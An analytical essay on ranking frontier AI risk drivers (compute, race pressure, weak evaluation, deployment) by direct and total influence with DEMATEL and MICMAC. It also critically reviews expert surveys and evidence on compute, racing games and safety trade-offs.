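Weak evaluation is a net cause in the direct scores, where it gives 4 and receives 3. When indirect influence is included, it gives 0.97 and receives 1.10, so DEMATEL would class it as a net receiver, though the margin is so small that the label means little.

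The last row counts only influence on harm. Deployment ranks first and weak evaluation second, although weak evaluation has the least total influence on the system. Both score 3 for their direct effect on harm. They remain tied when two-step paths are added, but deployment's three-step paths to harm add up to 27 and weak evaluation's to 3. Most of that 27 comes from paths in which deployment increases race pressure, which then leads to weaker evaluation or more deployment.

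Race pressure and compute have no direct link to harm, so a direct ranking would give them both zero. But race pressure's total effect is 0.53, about two-thirds of deployment's. On this map, race pressure has the most influence on the system, while deployment and weak evaluation have more influence on harm.

Once its order has settled, MICMAC can't show the difference between a driver's effect on harm and its overall influence. In *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, Benzi and Klymko (2013) prove that if every driver can reach every other, very long paths produce the same order whatever positive weights the analyst gives to their end points. In the invented example this is true even if harm is the only end point that counts. From the sixth power on, race pressure ranks first in the column for harm, followed by compute, deployment and weak evaluation,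 the same order as in the full row sums. Nearly all the steps in a long path go round the loops among the drivers, so where the path ends hardly affects the comparison. An analyst who wants a ranking by effect on harm needs a method that gives short paths more weight, such as DEMATEL.

### What decides whether the order changes

For DEMATEL there is an exact condition. Every path from a driver starts with a direct link, and then either stops or continues as a path from the next driver. If *rᵢ* is the direct influence that driver *i* gives, *tᵢ* its total influence and *s* the scaling divisor, then

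tᵢ = (rᵢ / s) × (1 + mᵢ)

where *mᵢ* is the average total influence of the variables that *i* acts on, with stronger links counting for more. A driver's total is its scaled direct score multiplied by a bonus for acting on influential variables.

A lower-ranked driver *j* overtakes a higher-ranked driver *i* when (1 + mⱼ) / (1 + mᵢ) is larger than rᵢ / rⱼ, the ratio of their direct scores. In the example, *m* is 1.41 for race pressure and 0.83 for deployment, so 1 + *m* is about 1.3 times as large for race pressure. This is just enough to overtake deployment, whose direct score is 1.2 times race pressure's. Compute overtakes weak evaluation by a much wider margin. Weak evaluation's direct score is 1.33 times compute's, but *m* is 1.89 for compute and 0.46 for weak evaluation, so 1 + *m* is almost twice as large for compute.

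The formula also explains why a large direct lead is hard to overturn. Deployment's direct score is twice compute's, while compute's bonus is only about 1.6 times deployment's, so deployment stays ahead.

#### Pairs that cannot change places

Some pairs of drivers keep their order however the analyst weights the paths. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of ways to rank the members of a network, describes the principle that a member with all of another's connections, and perhaps more, cannot be less central. Schoch and Brandes formalised this principle for networks whose links have no direction or strength. A causal map needs a slightly stricter form. If driver A affects each of the remaining variables at least as strongly as driver B does, and affects B at least as strongly as B affects A, then A has at least as much total influence as B under DEMATEL, with any divisor large enough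 for the sum to converge.

Two pairs in the example meet this condition. Deployment matches or beats weak evaluation on every link, and race pressure does the same against compute. So deployment ranks above weak evaluation, and race pressure above compute, in the direct ranking, DEMATEL's total, MICMAC's settled order and the total effect on harm. (Relation is an exception for the second pair because it subtracts influence received.) The other four pairs each change order in at least one of those rankings.

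*Zoo of Centralities* also describes a way to summarise the partial ranking that remains without a chosen weighting. The analyst lists every complete ranking that respects the fixed pairs, then averages each driver's position across them. Six rankings are possible here. Race pressure and deployment tie at an average position of 1.67, and compute and weak evaluation tie at 3.33. This result is modest, but it doesn't depend on a scaling divisor.

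If every pair is fixed in this way, indirect influence cannot change the order. *Network Evolution Based on Centrality* (2009) shows that ranking by number of links gives the same order as ranking by any measure based on paths in nested networks, where the neighbours of any member include those of every member with fewer links. A map of AI drivers would be nested only if the drivers differed in how much they affected but not in what they affected. That seems unlikely when some drivers act mainly on harm and others mainly on one another.

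#### Sparse and dense maps

The bonus has little effect on the ranking when the map is dense. If every driver acts on all the others at similar strength, each one's *m* is an average over nearly the same set of drivers, so the bonuses are nearly equal and the ranking by direct influence stays the same. On a sparse map, two drivers may act on entirely different parts of the system, so their bonuses can differ more.

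Simulations fit this reasoning. In *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*, Tripathi, Bachmann and colleagues generated about 600,000 random matrices with 20 to 100 variables and filled 5% to 100% of the cells with scores from 1 to 3. They then compared the direct ranking with DEMATEL's total ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For the two indices they used, the lowest correlations were 0.62 and 0.66, in matrices with 34 and 32 links. The highest were about 0.99, for example in a matrix with 228 links.

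Those two indices were influence given divided by influence received, and influence given multiplied by influence received, so the figures don't carry over exactly to a ranking by influence given alone. Tripathi and colleagues also placed their links at random, whereas a panel's links have a structure. The invented example has links in half of its 20 cells, and its order still changes because so much of the total link strength is in links that lead to harm.

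They also counted how many variables switched between being net causes and net receivers. When they drew the line exactly where the two roles balance, at least one variable switched in more than half of the sparser matrices (5% to 25% of cells filled). More than a tenth of the variables switched in fewer than 1% of matrices. Leaving a neutral zone between the two roles removed most of the switches, as one would expect if most of them involved near-ties like the one for weak evaluation.

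The range from 5% to 25% matters because expert maps often fall within it. Arcade and colleagues say that in their experience a satisfactory matrix has about 20% of its cells filled. Duperrin and Godet filled about 10% in their nuclear study.

A dense matrix may also mean that the panel added direct links as shortcuts for indirect effects, the double counting that Arcade and colleagues warn against. The direct ranking then already includes some indirect influence, which brings the two rankings closer together. Tripathi and colleagues found fewer changes of role in matrices with many such shortcuts, and they warn that the total ranking is useless or wrong if the shortcuts are arbitrary or derived from indirect effects. Close agreement between the two rankings is therefore not evidence that a panel scored the links well.

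Jodlbauer, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of cross impact matrices*, studied the settled order instead and also found that it can differ greatly from the direct one. Adding direct links made the order more likely to settle. They advise managers whose order won't settle to look for missing links and add them. That makes sense if the panel overlooked links it believes exist, but adding others just to make the order settle would produce a stable ranking of a system that nobody had described.

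#### The weight on longer paths

The rankings also stay close when the scaling divisor is large enough to give long paths little weight. The size required depends on the map. Benzi and Klymko show that, as the divisor grows, members with many others two steps away approach their direct ranking more slowly, because those others supply the largest correction to the direct score.

Tests on social, biological, computer and road networks suggest a rule of thumb based on the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to the scaling divisor. When the ratio is below 0.5, the ranking should be very close to the direct one, and when it is above 0.9, very close to the long-path one, especially near the top. In the invented example, the eigenvalue is 2.93 and the divisor is 6, so the ratio is 0.49. By that rule the direct and total rankings should nearly agree, but all four drivers change places. A rule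 based on much larger networks may not suit a map with a handful of drivers and an end point that receives a third of all the direct influence.

A NASA medical map shows the effect on a larger scale. Rehm, Matar and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of the Katz parameter on node ranking*, used a prototype informed by specialists, with 99 medical conditions that astronauts might develop and 1,078 links, each giving the probability that one condition leads to another. They ranked the conditions by the productive time a crew member could expect to lose to whatever followed, and so by their effect on a harm.

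When Rehm and colleagues didn't discount longer paths, condition I ranked ninth and condition J ranked tenth. Paths of two and three steps had put I ahead. When they multiplied the weight by 0.4 at each step, J rose to eighth and I dropped out of the top ten. The third and fourth conditions also swapped, while the first two kept their places. Both rankings include indirect influence, so comparing them doesn't show how far either differs from a ranking based only on direct influence. Rehm and colleagues argue that no single discount is best, because a suitable one depends on the mission's length and how many progressions could realistically happen during it.

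### How to report a change

Saying that the ranking "changed" covers anything from a near-tie tipping over to a complete reshuffle. Spearman's correlation is the usual summary. If *dᵢ* is the number of places that driver *i* moves and *n* is the number of drivers, then, with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

In the invented example, each driver moves one place between the direct and the DEMATEL ranking, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and ρ is 0.6. Including harm, which comes last in both rankings because it influences nothing else, would raise ρ to 0.8 without changing the order of the drivers. Analysts should leave such end points out of the calculation. ρ also distinguishes poorly between rankings of only four drivers, since five of the 24 possible orders would correlate with the direct ranking at 0.6 or higher.

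*Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) uses four figures to compare measures on simulated networks: the rank correlation, how often the top place stays the same, the share of members that change rank, and the largest move. The same figures can be calculated for a single map. The last row below gives them for the African development study mentioned earlier, using the direct and MICMAC ranks that Arcade and colleagues list for all 65 variables.

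| Compared with the direct ranking | Rank correlation | Same leader | Changed rank | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, DEMATEL | 0.60 | No | 4 of 4 | 1 place |
| Invented example, MICMAC | 0 | No | 4 of 4 | 2 places |
| African study, MICMAC | 0.92 | Yes | 61 of 65 | 20 places |

In the African study, the direct and MICMAC rankings are highly correlated and share nine of their top ten variables, but the average variable moved more than six places. Inadequate land management fell from 27th to 47th, while the influence of the Western model of development rose from 25th to 12th. The two top fives share only one variable, economic management capacity, so four of a government's five main priorities would depend on which ranking it used.

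Ranks also don't show how close the scores are. In the invented example, race pressure's total is 0.18 above deployment's, a lead of about 10%, while compute's is 0.47 above weak evaluation's, a lead of almost 50%, yet both changes count as one place. The original leads in direct influence were also small, at one point each, or 0.17 after division by 6.

Rehm and colleagues propose that two rankings disagree about a pair only if they put it in opposite orders and the gap between the scores reaches a threshold in both. They set the threshold so that 5% of the gaps between pairs of conditions fell below it. That works with 99 conditions, which make 4,851 pairs, but four drivers make only six pairs. A small panel study would need to base its threshold on something else, such as how much members' scores for each link vary.

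If that threshold were 0.1, both changes in the invented example would count as disagreements. At 0.2 neither would, because the direct ranking would not clearly separate either pair. Compute would still rank clearly above weak evaluation in the total ranking, but race pressure and deployment would be too close to separate in either ranking.

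## What have expert studies of AI risks found?

Some expert panels have scored how strongly one AI risk affects another, but the risks they scored were faults in generative AI products or obstacles to adopting AI. Other panels have rated racing and other frontier dangers, but only one at a time. Searches up to December 2026 found no published map of frontier risk drivers that ranks them by both direct and total influence, though they could have missed one described in other terms.

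*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, proposes causal mapping. Its example maps the factors that lead to "machine intelligence", such as concept formation and flexible memory, and it suggests that factors with more outgoing arrows may be especially crucial. Counting outgoing arrows ranks factors by their direct influence and gives every link the same weight. The catalogue separately lists the Delphi method for estimating how likely systemic risks are. Combining the two methods would come close to the missing expert study of direct and indirect influence among AI risk drivers.

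### Links between the risks of generative AI

*Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) comes closest to a measured map of how AI risks influence each other. It covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra took 14 risks from published literature and asked 45 people how strongly each one influences every other. The group consisted of 15 developers, 15 professionals who use generative AI at work, and 15 policymakers and regulators. Each person filled in a spreadsheet alone, making 182 judgements on a six-level scale from "no influence" to "very high influence".

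Jonnala and colleagues used a variant of DEMATEL called grey DEMATEL. This method converts each verbal answer into a range of numbers (a "grey" number), because words like "high" are vague. It then reduces the ranges to single values and continues as in ordinary DEMATEL. They analysed each group separately and published the three total influence matrices, but not the direct influence matrices.

The row sums of the printed matrices give each risk's total influence. Here are nine of the 14, with their rank in brackets:

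| Total influence given | Developers | Users | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 3.03 (1) | 2.33 (3) | 2.52 (1) |
| Poorly explained output | 2.35 (2) | 2.22 (4) | 2.40 (3) |
| Improper usage | 2.28 (3) | 2.52 (2) | 2.39 (4) |
| Confidential data in prompts | 2.15 (5) | 1.10 (12) | 1.22 (10) |
| Output bias | 2.14 (6) | 2.07 (6) | 2.31 (5) |
| Toxic output | 2.12 (7) | 2.76 (1) | 2.47 (2) |
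| Copyright infringement | 1.98 (9) | 1.24 (10) | 1.18 (12) |
| Hardware vulnerabilities | 1.96 (10) | 0.34 (14) | 0.37 (14) |
| Software security issues | 1.54 (14) | 0.63 (13) | 0.75 (13) |

Adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model behave in unintended ways) rank first for developers and policymakers. Toxic output (offensive or harmful content) ranks first for users.

These sums don't match the paper's commentary. Jonnala and colleagues write that toxic output has the highest direct and total influence for developers, but it ranks seventh in the developers' matrix. They call its link to improper usage the strongest in the study. In the developers' matrix, that link is 0.17, lower than the 0.27 for toxic output's effect on adversarial prompts, and it isn't the largest entry in the other two matrices either. They also single out toxic output's effect on hallucinations (made-up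 facts), which at 0.07 is its weakest effect on any other risk.

The policymakers' results have a similar problem. The commentary includes "regulatory non-compliance" among their three most pressing risks, but the code it uses for that risk stands for copyright infringement in the list of definitions. Whichever risk the policymakers were scoring, it has the lowest prominence of all 14. Readers would do better to work from the study's matrices and ignore the verbal rankings.

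The questionnaire may also have raised one score. The spreadsheet's example of how to fill in the grid was the effect of toxic output on improper usage, which the commentary later presents as the strongest link.

#### Causes and effects

DEMATEL's relation index, the influence a risk has on other risks minus the influence it receives from them, also differs by group. The risk with the highest index is improper usage for developers (+0.36), poorly explained output for users (+0.73) and output bias for policymakers (+1.03). Poorly explained output is the only risk that ranks in the top two for all three groups. Software security issues have the lowest index in every group, at −0.33 for developers and −1.50 for both users and policymakers.

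For developers, adversarial prompts have the most influence on other risks, but other risks influence them even more, so they count as a net effect. A ranking by relation (influence given minus influence received) would place them second from last.

Some of the links are hard to believe. In the users' matrix, toxic output affects hardware vulnerabilities with a strength of 0.19, while hardware vulnerabilities affect toxic output with a strength of only 0.05. A flaw in a server could let an attacker alter a model to produce toxic text, but it is much less clear how toxic text could create a flaw in a server. Perhaps some respondents read the grid the wrong way round, or scored how often two problems occur together. If a whole group had swapped rows and columns, its results would reverse cause and effect, and the calculations would not reveal the mistake.

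#### Differences between the groups

Jonnala and colleagues compared the groups by calculating a Euclidean distance for each risk, a single number for how far apart two groups' scores are. In their chart, developers are between 0.3 and 0.8 away from each of the other groups, while users and policymakers are less than 0.1 apart on every risk. The matrices show the same pattern, with about two-thirds of the 196 cells in the users' matrix within 0.01 of the policymakers' figure. This is remarkably close for two separate panels of 15 people, and Jonnala and colleagues do not explain it.

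Jonnala and colleagues report the widest disagreement over adversarial prompts, data bias and output bias, and broad agreement on hardware vulnerabilities. By total influence, though, the groups differ most on hardware vulnerabilities, which score 1.96 among developers and 0.34 and 0.37 in the other two groups. Developers may know more about ways to attack hardware, or they may have given higher scores to weak links, since their matrix has far fewer low entries than the other two.

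#### Direct and total rankings compared

Jonnala and colleagues did not compare direct and total rankings, but their matrices make an approximate comparison possible. Rearranging DEMATEL's formula recovers the scaled direct matrix *N* from the total matrix *T*:

N = T(I + T)⁻¹

The result is only approximate, because the printed entries have two decimals, and it assumes that the analysts used the standard formula. The row sums of *N* then rank the risks by direct influence. Spearman's correlation shows how far that ranking agrees with the total one, and how far the groups agree with each other:

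| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct and total, developers | 0.99 |
| Direct and total, users | 0.99 |
| Direct and total, policymakers | 1.00 |
| Total, users and policymakers | 0.96 |
| Total, developers and policymakers | 0.68 |
| Total, developers and users | 0.60 |

Counting indirect influence hardly changes the rankings. Each group's top risk stays first, and no risk moves by more than one place. Indirect influence makes up about two-thirds of the total in all three groups, but it is spread across the risks in nearly the same proportions as direct influence, as expected in a densely connected map. For developers, every risk's total is roughly three times its direct score, so all risks gain almost the same proportion from affecting other influential risks.

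In this study, the choice of group affected the rankings much more than the choice between direct and total influence. Toxic output ranks first for users and seventh for developers by total influence, and switching to direct influence moves it by at most one place in any group.

We shouldn't expect the same of a frontier map. Most of the 14 risks are properties of a single product or of the way people use it, and a respondent can see some connection between almost any two. The list leaves out compute, race pressure, weak evaluation and deployment. It also doesn't include a final harm, and the two rankings in the invented example differed because of a link to harm. Jonnala and colleagues say that they did not quantify or simulate cascading effects, so even for generative AI the matrices record opinions about influence and don't test whether influence spreads as the formula assumes.

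### Why barriers to adoption are weak evidence

Other researchers have applied the same methods to the adoption of AI. *Analyzing the Adoption Challenges of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2022) used DEMATEL with ten experts to study what stops Chinese cities from adopting AI and networked sensors. Each expert filled in a matrix showing how each challenge influences every other. The study cites earlier DEMATEL work on sustainable buildings, buying food online and supply chains. The cold-chain study by Ahmad and colleagues also used DEMATEL, together with interpretive structural modelling.

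These studies show that experts can fill in an influence matrix about AI and that the methods will turn it into a ranking. They provide little evidence about catastrophe, mainly because they examine AI adoption instead. A barrier ranks high if it helps to keep an organisation from using AI, and some such barriers make harm less likely. A demanding safety test, for example, would hinder adoption but protect against harm. A barrier's high score for hindering adoption can't be used as a risk score, even with the sign reversed, because a test that delays a harmless product and one that stops a dangerous model look the same to the adopter.

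Studies of risks to a company have a related limit. They cover losses the company itself would bear, such as wasted spending, lawsuits or angry customers, but the harms that worry people about frontier AI would fall mostly on outsiders. A manager might reasonably give a low score to the link between a hurried release and a cyberattack on someone else's power grid, because the attack would have little effect on the company.

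Many people have watched an AI project stall and can describe from experience what delayed it, but nobody has seen a development race lead to a million deaths. A panel scoring the links in that chain of events would therefore have to rely on theory, analogy and smaller incidents.

### Frontier risks rated one at a time

In a recent study, Saeri and colleagues did ask a much larger panel about catastrophe. They ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Except in a final question about their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Competitive dynamics had 68 raters and governance failure had 155.

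For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

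Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Under pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and inequality and unemployment and power centralisation at 11% each. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

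| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close to rank the top five. The percentages differ more, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. The range is 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues give a single range of 14–17% for competitive dynamics and governance failure, which implies about 14% for governance failure.

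The study describes the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and uses 10% only as a convenient line for comparison. The experts who took part may also worry more than those who declined. Even so, the study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk regard racing as one of the most serious items on the list.

For the last question, all the experts, including those with no special knowledge of a given risk, picked up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five, despite having one of the highest severity scores. This may be because people asked what will cause harm think first of the immediate cause, such as a weapon or a lie, rather than the race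 behind it. But a different set of people answered this question, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Does racing create other risks?

Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, thinks competitive dynamics differ in kind from the other leading risks. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes him calling them "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In causal map terms, he is claiming that they have a large indirect influence on harm.

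Some of the written answers support it. Saeri and colleagues report that experts named race pressure and first-mover advantage as conditions that enable the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues themselves add that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups the experts held most responsible for safety, could then both weaken instead of making up for each other's failures.

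The ratings can't be used to test any of this. Suppose racing causes most of the danger from cyberattacks in one world, while in another the two are just as dangerous but unrelated. Experts who understood their own world perfectly could give the same two ratings in both. Each rating estimates how bad one risk might get, but drawing a map also requires knowing how a change in one risk would affect another.

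A high rating for racing also doesn't show whether its influence is direct or indirect, because the categories overlap. If a race led to a catastrophe, one expert might count all of it under competitive dynamics, while another might count only what they hadn't already counted under dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the percentages into a probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about joint probabilities and the outcomes are probably correlated.

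The mitigation scenario shows several risks changing at once, but this may not be enough to separate direct from indirect influence. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that competition between companies or countries may be one reason some risks stay above 10% even with mitigations. Yet the experts expected the same mitigations to cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, and the dangers from AI's dangerous capabilities and from weapons by a little over two-fifths. If competition were the main reason those two risks stay high, one might expect them to fall about as steeply as the danger from competition itself.

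That comparison is only weak evidence against a dominant role for racing. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so an expert on racing may have imagined a treaty while an expert on weapons imagined better filters. They also can't tell from their data which of three explanations accounts for the large falls among the higher-rated risks: the measures may work better there, some may already be under way, or a risk that starts higher may have more room to fall.

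Researchers could ask about influence explicitly with only a few more questions. They could ask the same expert to estimate the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 if race pressure stayed high, and again if it fell sharply for some outside reason. The difference between the estimates would measure the total effect that the expert attributes to racing. To find the direct effect, they would need to ask the second question with the quality of testing and the timing of releases held fixed. The answers would not prove that racing has the effect, but they would at least be opinions about the link between racing and cyberattacks.

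One of the study's ratings does include causal influence. The experts scored how responsible each of seven groups is for dealing with each risk, and the study defined responsibility as a combination of a group's duty to act, its ability to act, and how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI scored highest, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. Infrastructure providers, including those that supply computing power and data, scored comparatively low, even though the other risks depend on what they supply.

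That low score doesn't show that compute has little influence, because an expert could regard compute as essential to almost every AI catastrophe and still think that a data centre has no duty to police its customers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement over infrastructure providers depends on how much weight to give distant causes compared with immediate ones. The same choice separates a total ranking from a direct one, but here it is mixed up with a moral judgement about who ought to act.

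### An earlier attempt to connect the ratings

Three years before the Delphi experts gave their ratings, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used another survey to try to build a network from separate ratings. Their paper, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as race dynamics, the speed of progress and international governance. Each dimension had three or four possible states, called conditions, for a total of 47. Race dynamics, for example, could be cooperation, isolation, monopolisation or an arms race.

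They approached AI companies, universities, risk researchers and people in defence and intelligence, and also recruited through online forums and conferences. They received 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how large its impact would be. The impact questions needed more speculation, which may explain the difference. Some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100 were:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
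|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI capability) | 88 | 45 |
| Arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced general AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Monopolisation | 71 | 63 |
| International cooperation | 13 | 37 |

An arms race had almost the highest impact of all 47 conditions in the survey, and respondents thought it the most likely of the four forms of competition. The concern about racing therefore predates the 2025 Delphi study. The survey's other findings are more dated. Respondents answered before current AI systems existed, and they thought advanced general AI would most likely take 20 to 40 years to arrive.

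Kilian and colleagues wanted to know how the conditions depend on one another. *scenario mapping advanced ai risk request for participation*, a forum post apparently recruiting for this survey, described a planned network of "influence paths" that would suggest how an action in one area could affect others. But the researchers told respondents to judge each condition independently and worked out the connections afterwards. They built a grid with the 47 conditions as both rows and columns, and filled each cell with the average of the two conditions' ratings.

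The grid contains no information about influence, although it looks like an influence matrix. The cell for fast takeoff and an arms race has an impact of 87, the average of 88 and 86. That value would be the same if an arms race made a fast takeoff more likely, made it less likely, or had no effect on it. It is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which is the cause and which is the effect.

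Adding up the rows doesn't help. If *xᵢ* is the rating of condition *i*, *n* the number of conditions and *S* the sum of all the ratings, then the row sum without the diagonal is

½ [(n − 2) xᵢ + S]

Since *n* and *S* are the same for every row, the row sums have the same order as the original ratings. Kilian and colleagues removed pairs that contradict each other, such as two different takeoff speeds, which can shift the sums slightly. Any such shift comes from which cells they deleted, and no respondent said how strongly one condition affects another.

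They also calculated correlations between the ratings, after averaging the conditions within each dimension. Race dynamics and the choice of safety techniques had a correlation of 0.991, and risk and governance had a correlation of −0.76. The first figure describes how opinions about racing and safety techniques vary together, and does not show whether either affects the other. The ratings could be closely correlated even if neither did, for example because some respondents give high scores to everything, or because both sets of ratings depend on how soon a respondent expects powerful AI.

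## How strong is the evidence for the links between compute, racing, evaluation and deployment?

The evidence supports the direction of most of the main links between compute, race pressure, weak evaluation and deployment, but it doesn't establish how strong any of them is. This uncertainty affects estimates of indirect influence more than direct influence, because the strength of a path is the product of its links' strengths. Suppose a panel scores two links at 2 each, but the true strength of each could be anywhere from 1 to 3. The two-step path scores 4, but its true strength could be anywhere from 1 to 9. Adding a third such link raises the score to 8 and widens the range to between 1 and 27.

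### Compute and capability

Compute affects deployment mainly by making AI systems more capable, since a company with a better model has more to release. The four-driver map has no separate entry for capability, so the arrow from compute to deployment includes this step.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, although some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

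Both statements can be true because companies also need compute for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas for improving a model, and the tests use the same chips as training. Some of compute's effect on capability is therefore indirect, through the algorithms researchers find in these experiments. Panel members who consider only the final training run would give compute a lower score than members who also consider the experiments.

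Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate the effect of compute for experiments. If *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research, then

software progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling compute alone would speed up progress by 37%, and doubling labour alone by 46%. Tadepalli was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By Tadepalli's account, the assessment attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong incentive to buy more compute, because their ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Counting that extra compute brings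 AI's share below 50%.

This estimate is based on an argument about incentives, so figures for what Anthropic spent could show it is wrong. Some of those figures may become available, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute and includes a first snapshot.

Compute and algorithms may not be separable, even in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or not at all in small training runs and more in larger ones. In a made-up example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The gain at the larger scale needs both the algorithm and the compute, and an influence matrix has no cell for two drivers acting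 together.

Better data can also reduce the compute needed to train a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while improvements in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so they could easily have missed designs that help only in larger runs. They also scored the models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

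Pretraining progress became much faster in 2026, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. A graph of loss against release date can't show how much of the speedup came from compute and how much from data, algorithms or AI-assisted research.

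Taking compute away from a company would be a more direct test, and something close to this may now be happening in China. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to postpone its next flagship model to 2027.

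These are forecasts from people close to companies that the rule would hurt. The results may also be hard to interpret because, at about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic became better at blocking distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. One source says this had already delayed Z.AI's flagship. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, a company short of compute can make up part of the shortage with better algorithms.

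### Race pressure and safety effort

The evidence that race pressure draws effort away from safety comes from games, economic theory and the conduct of real companies.

#### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced each other by choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Depending on their group, players who always chose Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

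The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

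The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper's title comes from this claim. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter after adjusting for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the reduction was about a fifth and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

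These results need a second experiment to confirm them, because researchers who search for patterns after their main hypotheses fail are more likely to find some by chance. The experiment also can't show how many more unsafe choices people made because of race pressure, since every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices paid more in each round, so some people would presumably have made them without any competition. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, while a serious AI accident could harm everyone.

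#### Role-playing games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which participants act as AI companies and governments. They make more complex decisions than participants in the laboratory race, but the game has no experimental control. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They concluded that races had destabilising effects in the game and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

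Games like this can reveal mechanisms that a panel might overlook, such as an agreement that collapses when one side suspects the other of cheating. But the games are poor evidence of how strong a link is, because their designers decide in advance how speed and safety affect the outcome. The results therefore partly reflect the designers' prior beliefs.

#### A model of the prize and the danger

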